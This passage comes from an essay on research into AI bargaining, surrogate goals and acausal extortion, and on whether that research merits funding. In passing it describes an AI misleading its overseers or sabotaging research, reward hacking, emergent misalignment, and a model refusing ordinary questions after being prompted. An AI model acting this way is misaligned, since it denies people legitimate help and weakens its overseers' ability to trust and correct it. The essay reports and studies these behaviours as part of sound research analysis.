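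An Alice who makes more threats because she expects a fallback fits the same pattern. Participation independence doesn't exclude her, because she would threaten Bob whether or not he took part. Foreknowledge independence does, because she wouldn't have threatened him if she had known he would opt out. The 2024 proof requires only participation independence and the beliefs described above. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary, but it looks important for threats.

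DiGiovanni also accepts that the 2024 algorithm needs reworking, because it offers the fallback to anyone who uses a program of the right kind, however aggressively that program renegotiates. He expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but nobody has confirmed it formally. The proof also assumes that the players commit independently, so it doesn't cover an agent that announces its commitment early to influence others. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption.

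This research concerns AIs that can inspect one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even for these AIs, the ability to verify another agent's decision-making may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. Distant agents fit the assumption about independent commitments quite well, since neither can announce anything to the other. But the proof also requires each agent to know exactly how the other's program would have responded to a different program, and a distant agent could only infer this.

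### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Reading an AI's goals or code is difficult, and reading a human negotiator's mind is harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that depend only on promises whose violation would be visible afterwards. A court or the threat of a damaged reputation could enforce such promises.

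One option is disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. Deciding whether a game has any disarmament that is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that is fast for all large games. Checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. That problem is probably easier, but nobody knows a fast general method for it either.

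Another option is a token game. Two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. In the token game, they write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper and turn them over together instead of acting directly. They have promised to then run a lottery over real actions, with odds set according to what they wrote, so that an outcome worth v to a country becomes worth 0.6v + 2.

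The payoffs of 5, 2, 0 and −10 then become 5, 3.2, 2 and −4. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last, apparently by mistake.) Neither country is worse off in any outcome, and the payoffs keep the same structure, so the countries should write down what they would actually have done. The lotteries can give these payoffs because they include outcomes the countries wouldn't reach by default, in which both claim the whole seaway but only one sends its navy. These outcomes are worth 8 to one country and −1 to the other, a higher total than any default outcome.

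When lotteries are allowed, a fast algorithm can always determine whether a token game of this kind exists. With two players, one exists if every default outcome leaves room for improvement, and none exists if two or more different default payoffs are already efficient. The second result holds because the token game must change each player's payoffs by a straight-line formula, from v to mv + b, and can't change an efficient payoff without making a player worse off. If the formula leaves two different values unchanged, it can't change any others.

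This rules out a token game for Alice and Bob, because "no threat" and "Bob pays" are both efficient. They would need another scheme from the paper, in which all the players credibly reveal what they would have done and promise to do something else in specified cases. An SPI of this type exists whenever at least one default outcome is inefficient. Alice could promise not to press the button whenever she would have pressed it, and leave the other outcomes unchanged. However, people can rarely prove what they would have done, and this promise again means that Alice loses nothing if Bob refuses.

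These results are useful for companies, countries and AIs that can monitor each other. They offer little protection against acausal threats, because Bob will never find out whether Alice kept her promise, and no court has power over both of them.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) did the only experimental work on surrogate goals so far, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about his restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount. Each scenario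 also has a pointless version, in which the extorter threatens to do something nobody has reason to mind, such as spend the money on baking pizzas.

The models either gave in or refused, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in. They compared these approaches:

- Simple prompting explains surrogate goals to the model and asks it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to give the same answers to surrogate threats as to ordinary ones.
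- The three-step method asks the model whether it faces a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then shows the rewritten version to a fresh copy of the conversation that contains no mention of surrogate goals. In a variant, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

The fresh start matters because a model with information showing that the threat is harmless might be less likely to give in. The extorter would then have no reason to prefer the surrogate threat.

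Fine-tuning matched the models' ordinary responses best, with the three-step method close behind and simple prompting far worse. Oesterheld and colleagues then tested for side effects with 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat, since an agent with this surrogate goal shouldn't, for example, campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' choices least, by roughly 1% to 5%. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and simple prompting by a little over 5% if the model reasoned in writing first and more than 10% if it didn't. Simple prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but didn't affect GPT-4. The researchers favour the three-step method overall.

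These results are encouraging, but they address a fairly narrow question. The models are old (the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024). GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Every scenario came with an obvious surrogate version of the threat, whereas in a real dispute a target could respond in many ways and a third party might be affected. The study also tested only targets, so it doesn't show whether an extorter would believe that the target has the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

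The researchers also had trouble getting models to produce sensible behaviour to copy. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as threats to bake pizzas, as readily as to real ones, which is a worse problem than lacking a surrogate goal. The researchers had to write longer instructions to correct both problems.

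This work is about ordinary threats, and an AI agent that negotiates for a business could use it directly. Applying it to distant extorters would take more work, because the three-step method looks for a threat in the text the model receives. Distant Alice sends no text, so the method would have to monitor conclusions the agent reached in its own reasoning.

### Work on acausal interaction itself

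In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk summarized earlier internal work on an "overseer's manual" for preventing high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. The summaries, written for collaborators who work on acausal safety, include a post on ways people might want AIs to be "wiser" so that the AIs avoid such mistakes.

The Center's review doesn't list the mistakes, but an AI might, for example, give in to an extorter it had only imagined, overestimate its link to a distant agent, or study distant extorters before settling its policy. An overseer who recognised these dangers could tell the AI to stop, or to settle its policy first. But the overseer would have to notice the problem in time, and some of these mistakes might happen entirely within the AI's reasoning.

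Making the AI wiser would reduce its dependence on the overseer. This goal is close to Wei Dai's wish for philosophically competent AIs, but it is also harder to define. Researchers can check whether an AI concedes equally often to two threats, but there is no agreed answer to many of the questions a wise AI would have to take a view on.

The Center also says that it might combine its proposals on SPIs with getting AIs to think about open-minded decision theory, though this is not yet a separate project. Open-minded decision theory lets an agent correct its starting beliefs when it learns of a possibility it had never considered.

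Of these efforts, the manual seems the least relevant to ordinary threats, although advice about when to commit would apply to them too. Greater wisdom should help an AI in almost any negotiation. Open-mindedness is riskier when agents meet, because a nearby extorter can exploit it more easily.

### Catching hasty commitments

An SPI can't help an AI that has already committed to something incompatible with it. DiGiovanni, in the Center's 2026 agenda, imagines a commitment race in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. An AI could promise to back down if it discovers a clash, but it might decide to commit unconditionally because it worries that others would otherwise demand more from it.

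The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models recommend commitments of this kind. Some will check whether a model endorses an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, including when a user has asked for such a commitment. Others will check whether a model suggests an SPI where one is clearly appropriate, whether it understands the concept after reading about it, and whether it is overconfident about questions that experts disagree on. The researchers plan to begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to further agents. They also want to see whether simple measures, such as giving the model good material about SPIs, improve its behaviour.

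DiGiovanni limits the tests to clear failures of reasoning because broader changes to how AIs bargain could have harmful side effects. He expects that such failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and he isn't sure how much researchers can learn about future models from current ones.

These evaluations may be the part of the agenda that carries over best to acausal threats. An agent can commit too early even if its rival is in another region of the universe, and the tests don't require the two to communicate. The evaluations are at least as useful for ordinary threats, where researchers can build realistic negotiations and observe the results.

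Developers could also rule out SPIs by accident. Suppose a company, as a precaution, forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The company could make an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. DiGiovanni thinks this would add very little risk of the AI acquiring bad values, though the AI would have to judge correctly that the change was a surrogate goal and that nobody was available. The Center plans to collect scenarios like this one, turn them into a checklist if it can, and write a case for AI companies to keep SPIs possible when they would give up little by doing so.

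The rest of the agenda prepares for AI systems to do some of the research. In the Center's experience, current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. The Center is building a benchmark to find out which tasks it can delegate. Its problems include spotting where a document confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs" and repairing a flawed proof whose correct version is unpublished. The Center hopes to have AI systems study how an AI's views on decision theory affect its willingness to use SPIs, and whether the views of early AIs will shape those of later ones. These questions matter for acausal threats because an AI's decision theory helps determine whether a distant extorter can influence it.

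## Does the case for funding hold up?

### What donors pay for now

Anyone who wants to fund research on acausal extortion will have trouble finding a budget for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk publishes its fundraising targets and plans, but its figures don't separate acausal research from its other work.

The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for 2026. It planned to hire one to three researchers to study the "personas" that language models adopt, one researcher to work out when it is safe to intervene against s-risks, and a community coordinator. The money would also pay for computing and keep its reserves at twelve months. None of this is research on acausal extortion. The closest item is the coordinator, one of whose three main duties concerns acausal safety. If the coordinator cost $90,000 a year and split their time evenly among the three duties (both assumptions are invented),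 $30,000 would go to acausal safety, or 7.5% of the total.

An earlier appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), gave the subject more weight. It set a minimum goal of $750,000 and named acausal interactions as one reason to give. The Center argued that few organisations were studying them and that, if people's choices bear on what distant agents do, those effects could be far larger than the ordinary ones. But this argument was mainly about evidential cooperation, and would hold even if no distant agent ever made a threat. The Center had also just suffered a funding shortfall, cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% and accepted voluntary pay cuts from staff. The $750,000 was meant to extend its reserves from six months to nine, so the larger sum doesn't show that the Center once ran a larger acausal programme. The Center's *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) lists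 19 supporters and marks the campaign as successfully completed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's reports mention other funders, but mostly in connection with ordinary conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute gave grants for the Center's research on whether an AI becomes spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* says the Center helped grow the field of cooperative AI by advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The Center on Long-Term Risk also runs a fund, which made ten grants in 2022. None of the descriptions mentions acausal extortion, but one grant topped up a master's scholarship for Johannes Treutlein, whose analysis of evidential cooperation came out the next year. When a grant supports a person rather than a topic, outsiders can't tell how much of the money went to acausal questions.

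Staffing figures have the same limitation. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk put the work on SPIs at about 2.5 full-time equivalents and called the area very neglected. One more full-time researcher would increase that workforce by about 40%. The center said it planned to hire, and it advertised a four-week online course for that August to train newcomers. But the staffing figure covers work on SPIs for AI conflict in general, and doesn't show how much of that work concerns agents that never meet.

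In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk assigned most of its research to experiments on language models, and none of the three topics it was considering was acausal. This is only weak evidence against funding acausal work, because the Center chose experiments partly to build a reputation and collaborate with AI companies.

### Which work depends on the answer?

A funder can sort the research by asking what each project would achieve if no distant agent ever made a threat.

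| Kind of work | Examples | Value if distant agents never make threats | Does the credibility of acausal extortion decide whether to fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict work | SPIs, surrogate goals, tests for hasty commitments, research on spite | Fewer and less harmful clashes between AIs that meet | No |
| Extortion-only work | Rules for when an AI should stop modelling distant extorters, ways to detect threats it has only imagined | Almost none | Yes |
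| Deferrable work | A general theory of bargaining between distant agents, the effect of an AI's decision theory on its use of SPIs | Some understanding of decision theory | No, because the issue is whether waiting would close off an option |

Ordinary conflict between AIs is enough to justify research on AI conflict. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld call for a game theory of highly advanced AI because AI systems will interact more often, and with higher stakes, as they come to control more of the world. DiGiovanni likes safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) because they don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. The SPIs he has in mind also leave each party's demands unchanged, which avoids both the extra clashes that higher demands would cause and the risk of exploitation that comes with lower ones. These arguments apply to AIs that share a planet, so they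 don't depend on acausal extortion being credible.

Extortion-only work, by contrast, would be nearly worthless if no distant agents make threats. But it isn't clearly separate from broader work on acausal trade. The Center's "overseer's manual" covers serious mistakes in all kinds of acausal trade, and some of its advice would be useful even if distant agents traded but never threatened each other.

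Some of the deepest questions can be deferred. DiGiovanni considers one of them, about decision theory and SPIs, less urgent or tractable than the Center's other projects. If acausal extortion is credible, somebody will eventually need the answer, but not necessarily now.

So a funder who concluded that acausal extortion is impossible could drop the extortion-only work and keep everything else. If the funder found it credible, they might also move some of the money for conflict work from schemes that rely on courts to tests for hasty commitments, which are useful however far apart the parties are.

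In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann asks what fraction of the expected harm from threats comes from extortion rather than retaliation, from AIs rather than people, and from threats against AIs rather than against people. To estimate the value of research on acausal extortion, a funder also needs to know what fraction comes from extorters who never meet their targets. It is probably small, since almost every condition for a successful threat is harder to satisfy at a distance. But there might be vastly more distant agents than nearby ones, in which case even a low rate of successful threats could add up to a lot of harm.

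### The case for paying

Supporters of funding can argue that a refused threat could lead to astronomical suffering. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most will want at least a few people to have thought about such threats.

Supporters of funding can also point to neglect. The first researchers in a field can choose the easiest important problems, so the fourth person to work on a subject should achieve more than the thousandth. But a subject can also be neglected because competent people looked at it and decided it was hopeless. That explanation is less likely here, because the ridicule that followed Roko's basilisk gave people a reason to avoid the subject without looking at it. Even so, a small grant could greatly increase total spending on the subject without achieving anything.

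The best argument for funding is that an AI might make irreversible mistakes early. DiGiovanni gives the example of surrogate goals, which arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Suppose Bob plans to give his AI a surrogate goal next year but fixes its demands today. He can demand a lot, because he knows that any threats carried out after a failed negotiation will hit something he doesn't care about. The other side can see this too and may refuse to cooperate. If the AI gets its surrogate goal first, it chooses its demands while it still minds the threats, but nobody can restore that order once the demands are fixed.

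Learning something too early can also be irreversible. Two farmers might agree to share their harvests in case one fails. If one finds out beforehand how her harvest will turn out, and the other knows she has, the deal collapses, because she would only want it if her harvest was going to fail. An AI that studied distant agents before settling how to deal with them could lose cooperative deals in the same way, or find that an extorter had already committed to a threat. Advice on what not to examine would have to reach the AI before it studied those agents.

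This makes a good case for acting soon, but for a much smaller programme than "solve acausal extortion", because most of what has to happen early is keeping options open.

### A rough estimate

The expected benefit of extortion-only work is roughly the product of four factors. The figures below are invented, and nobody has measured any of the factors.

| Factor | Higher guess | Lower guess |
|---|---|---|
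| Chance that powerful AI systems reason in a way that distant extorters can exploit | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that distant agents then make threats | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance that those threats do great harm | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of that harm which the research prevents | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.00009, or 9 in 100,000 | 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million |

Each factor is conditional on the ones above it having come true. Their product is the share of a full-scale catastrophe that the research prevents on average.

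The higher result is 900 times the lower one, although the two sets of guesses differ by at most a factor of ten on any line. Reasonable people could easily disagree that much about a single guess. For instance, whether distant agents make threats depends on how many resources they need to model their targets and how many targets refuse, and nobody can observe either.

Suppose that the research programme costs $1 million. A funder would then pay about $11 billion for each catastrophe averted in expectation on the higher guesses, and $10 trillion on the lower ones. Suppose also that spending $1 million on another AI safety project would reduce the chance of an equally bad outcome by 1 in 100,000. Extortion-only work would be about nine times as cost-effective as that project on the higher guesses, but only a hundredth as cost-effective on the lower ones, so the funder's decision depends on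 which guesses to believe.

Large stakes don't settle this, because the alternative also aims to prevent a catastrophe. If both outcomes are equally bad, making them both a million times worse doesn't change the comparison. A funder who thinks astronomical suffering is a hundred times worse than what the other project prevents could find the two equally worthwhile on the lower guesses. But that funder should also compare extortion-only work with conflict work, which aims to prevent the same kind of suffering and doesn't depend on distant agents making threats. A funder who responds to every doubt about the probabilities by imagining a worse outcome faces the problem known as Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough imagined harm can justify acting on any threat, however improbable.

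A better argument for funding is that someone who is unsure which column to believe should average them, and the average depends almost entirely on the higher figure. Extortion-only work beats the alternative above if the funder gives the higher guesses more than about an 11% chance of being right. A sceptic who is 80% confident in the lower column still gives the higher one a 20% chance, and so should fund the work.

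But this reasoning would support any speculative project with an enthusiastic advocate. A funder who looks at fifty such proposals and funds the one with the highest estimate will usually pick the one whose estimate is most inflated. Before giving the higher column an 11% chance, the funder should want evidence for it that doesn't come from people who already find the subject compelling. Researchers can get some evidence on the first factor by testing how AI systems reason about distant agents. They have only arguments about the second factor, whether distant agents make threats.

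### Could the work wait for better AI?

AI systems are getting better at research, and a future system might do in a week what takes a human researcher years. It might also be much better suited to a subject that consists almost entirely of reasoning about other minds. On this view, a funder should spend the money later.

DiGiovanni accepts part of this. He expects that the set of conceptual tasks AI can help with might grow quite quickly, and he agrees that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default, even if nobody works on them now. That default use limits what the research can achieve. For example, if AIs would use SPIs 90% of the time anyway, a programme that prevented a tenth of the failures would raise the figure only to 91%.

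But AI may not be able to do the hard parts soon. The Center finds current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, though it calls this evidence anecdotal, and the next model could make the finding out of date. DiGiovanni identifies two bottlenecks that may last longer. One is that people can't check conceptual research quickly, so they won't know which tasks they can trust an AI to do. The other is a lack of data and infrastructure suited to the subject. Companies that want AI to be better at engineering have little reason to fix either.

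He worries less about deliberate sabotage. Since SPIs make every party better off, even an AI with bad goals has no clear reason to corrupt research on them. The same isn't true of research on extortion alone, because an AI that wanted its overseers to believe they must give in to some distant power would have an obvious motive to mislead them.

DiGiovanni also cites Cooper and co-authors for the claim that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. An AI with a false belief about physics will eventually make a bad prediction and notice, while an AI that uses causal decision theory will judge any change to its decision theory by causal standards too. It may therefore never see its starting point as a mistake.

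Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2018 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. He imagines a causal agent facing an opponent who follows something like functional decision theory and predictably refuses to settle for less than $9.99. The causal agent settles for the penny. It could build a tougher successor, but it expects the opponent to hold out against any successor and sees no way for its decision to influence that, so it builds one that also settles for a penny. Critics replied that the opponent would have to know which agents had a causal ancestor, and that a causal AI could hide its history. One of them, Michael Cohen, added that if the first powerful AI can stop rivals from arising, it will never face such an opponent.

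People still disagree about how far decision theories converge. One LessWrong user thinks they are more like values than beliefs, so intelligent agents needn't end up with the same one. Another thinks they are more like the assumptions an agent starts with before it learns. Agents with different starting assumptions often reach the same conclusions, but an agent that starts by ruling something out completely will never believe it.

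If Cooper and co-authors are right, it matters which decision theory developers build into the first powerful systems, and developers can't leave that choice to the systems themselves. That is a good reason to study decision theory early, but it adds little to the case for funding research on extortion, because distant agents can't extort a causal AI or its successors. The AI at risk is one that does respond to distant agents. Wei Dai has pointed out that such an AI could go wrong while trying to improve itself, for example by simulating another agent for too long and so giving that agent a reason to commit to a demand.

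*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that training can shift a model's views by accident. It suggests that developers might easily reverse such a shift by training the model towards the views they want. If so, waiting is less risky than it looks, provided that somebody checks for these shifts. The paper proposes that one team try to produce the shift under realistic conditions while another tries to prevent it, which would be useful whether or not distant extorters exist.

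The case for funding the research now depends on how risky it is to wait. As a rough calculation, suppose better AI will make the research ten times cheaper, but there is a 5% chance that some AI makes an irreversible mistake first. Waiting then saves 90% of the cost and loses 5% of the expected benefit, so paying now is better only if the research is worth more than 18 times what it costs. Someone who believes the higher guesses might well think it is. But if developers could cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% with a simple precaution, the research would have to be worth more than 180 times its cost to justify paying now.

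One such precaution would be to tell an AI not to make irreversible commitments or model distant extorters in detail until its overseers have agreed on a policy. This doesn't require a theory of acausal extortion, but somebody has to write the instruction, test whether models follow it and persuade companies to adopt it, which is a modest project for one or two people.

### Could the research do harm?

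An acausal threat requires a target who has thought about the extorter. Researching these threats means thinking about extorters, so the research might create the danger it is supposed to reduce.

This worry isn't serious for human researchers, because people can't predict a distant extorter well enough for its threats to depend on what they do. Critch believes that no powerful information hazards in the subject survive careful reasoning. A few people have told him that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of someone they know. He blames the way writers have framed the subject, especially their fixation on the worst possible trades.

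AI systems are a harder case because they learn from what people publish. If a detailed catalogue of possible extorters and their demands ended up in a model's training data, the model would more easily predict what an extorter wants, and might treat the most discussed demand as the most likely one. The same material might also help the model recognise a bad argument for giving in. Nobody has tested which effect is larger, although this is one of the few questions about acausal extortion that an ordinary experiment could address.

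Attempts to improve how AIs bargain can also go wrong. For example, offering a harmless fallback can encourage more extreme demands. In 2025 the Center studied when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them.

The possibility of harm reduces the value of the research more than one might expect. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of reducing the harm from threats by 1% and a 40% chance of increasing it by 1%. The expected reduction is 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that the project's supporters would calculate if they ignored the risk. If the two chances are equal, larger stakes make the project riskier but leave its expected benefit at zero.

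The usual reply is to choose projects whose likely effect is clear. The Center does this by testing only for plain failures of reasoning. It also plans to keep its benchmark of SPI research for internal use, because a company that trained on it might produce a model with generally better conceptual reasoning, which could be dangerous for other reasons. These limits are sensible, and they also favour work on conflict, since researchers can at least see whether an intervention made a negotiation between two AIs that meet go better or worse.

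### How would a funder know whether it had worked?

If the research succeeds in deterring a distant agent from making a threat, nobody here will observe any effect, just as if the danger had never existed. Even a failure could go unnoticed, because the harm would occur in a region that nobody here can see.

The Center's research on personas is an example of what a funder gives up by paying for research on acausal extortion instead. Its researchers worked on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally, and they led work on a simple technique for preventing it. Anthropic, an outside group with its own models, then found that the technique also worked against reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. No outside group could run a similar check on a claim about how many distant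 extorters would threaten a refuser.

Parts of the subject are easier to check. Mathematicians can verify a proof about SPIs, and anyone with access to a model can repeat an experiment on surrogate goals. But ordinary conflict already justifies most of this research. Work that applies only to extortion tends to depend on claims about what very different minds would do, which readers can judge only by how convincing the arguments are.

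Secrecy makes this worse. In 2022 the Center said that it hadn't shared a significant majority of that year's conflict research with its target audiences. Some of it was unfinished, and two of its researchers had many ideas they hadn't written up. In 2025 it said that much of its work on when to intervene was still not public.

There are defensible reasons for leaving this work unpublished. Small organisations fall behind on writing, and a researcher who takes information hazards seriously will hesitate to publish. But a donor can't fully accept both that the work is too dangerous to publish and that its quality is evident. Confidential review would help. The Center already asks outside researchers for comments on drafts and sends some papers to academic conferences. A large funder could go further and pay a few game theorists who doubt the premise to read the unpublished work and report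 on its quality without disclosing its contents. Including sceptics matters because people who volunteer to read about acausal extortion are more likely than others to take it seriously.

Publishing doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. In 2022 the Center posted a series of articles on when technical work to reduce AI conflict makes a difference, and reported that the series "didn't get much engagement". Its fund also paid for six months of further research on whether other people's work on AI alignment makes such work redundant. Both projects addressed doubts a careful donor would have about conflict work. Research on extortion alone needs at least as much of this kind of criticism.

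### What else could the money do?

Many people who take AI risk seriously would spend the money on something else. One LessWrong user described falling prey to an acausal threat as an exotic way for an AI to fail, compared with the danger that AIs simply take over. Critch doesn't think the subject is silly, but he says that acausal considerations aren't particularly dominant in most views of AI safety. He thinks they mainly add some weight to values that people already hold, such as honesty, cooperation and nonviolence, and that they neither solve the problem of human survival nor make it less important.

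A donor concerned with s-risks could reply that surviving isn't enough, since an AI might refuse an extorter and bring about enormous suffering whether or not people fully control it. This is a fair reply to someone who would spend everything on preventing a takeover, but it is a weaker objection to funding conflict work, which addresses suffering directly.

Some precautions are simple enough to need little research. Baumann suggests checking whether an agent is being extorted before allowing it to transfer money or other resources. He had ordinary extortion in mind, but the idea also applies to acausal extortion. A target can give in to a distant extorter only by spending resources locally, so an overseer who reviews the purpose of an AI's large expenses might notice that it was spending heavily on the extorter's aims. This wouldn't stop a superintelligence that could deceive its overseers,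 and it wouldn't prevent harm that follows a refusal. Within those limits, it works without anyone having to decide which decision theory is correct.

Wei Dai's alternative, building AIs that are good at philosophy, is much more ambitious. He thinks any decision theory people devise today might have a flaw that other agents could exploit. He would rather use computing power to find such flaws than to act on any particular theory, at least until better philosophy provides a reason to do otherwise.

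Research on making AI reason well about open philosophical questions has a clear advantage over work on extortion alone. Such an AI would be useful for deciding what to value, how to treat other minds and how to share resources, even if no distant agent ever makes a threat. It would also help with threats nobody has thought of yet, which a list of known mistakes can't do.

In 2012 Yudkowsky raised a serious objection to having an AI answer philosophical questions that its designers can't answer themselves, which is that they wouldn't know which procedure leads to the right answer. He was thinking of programs written by hand. Language models learn to argue from human examples, so they can already criticise a philosophical argument without anyone having specified the correct method. But his objection still applies to checking the answer, because the designers wouldn't know whether the model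 had reached the right one.

So Dai's programme is no easier to verify than research on acausal extortion, and it is much larger. It is still the better investment of the two, because it doesn't depend on the second line of the estimate, the chance that distant agents make threats. The best use of a small grant is probably to test whether AI systems make hasty, irreversible commitments. A researcher can produce results within a year, other people can repeat the tests, and the work would protect an AI against some of the mistakes that a distant extorter could exploit.
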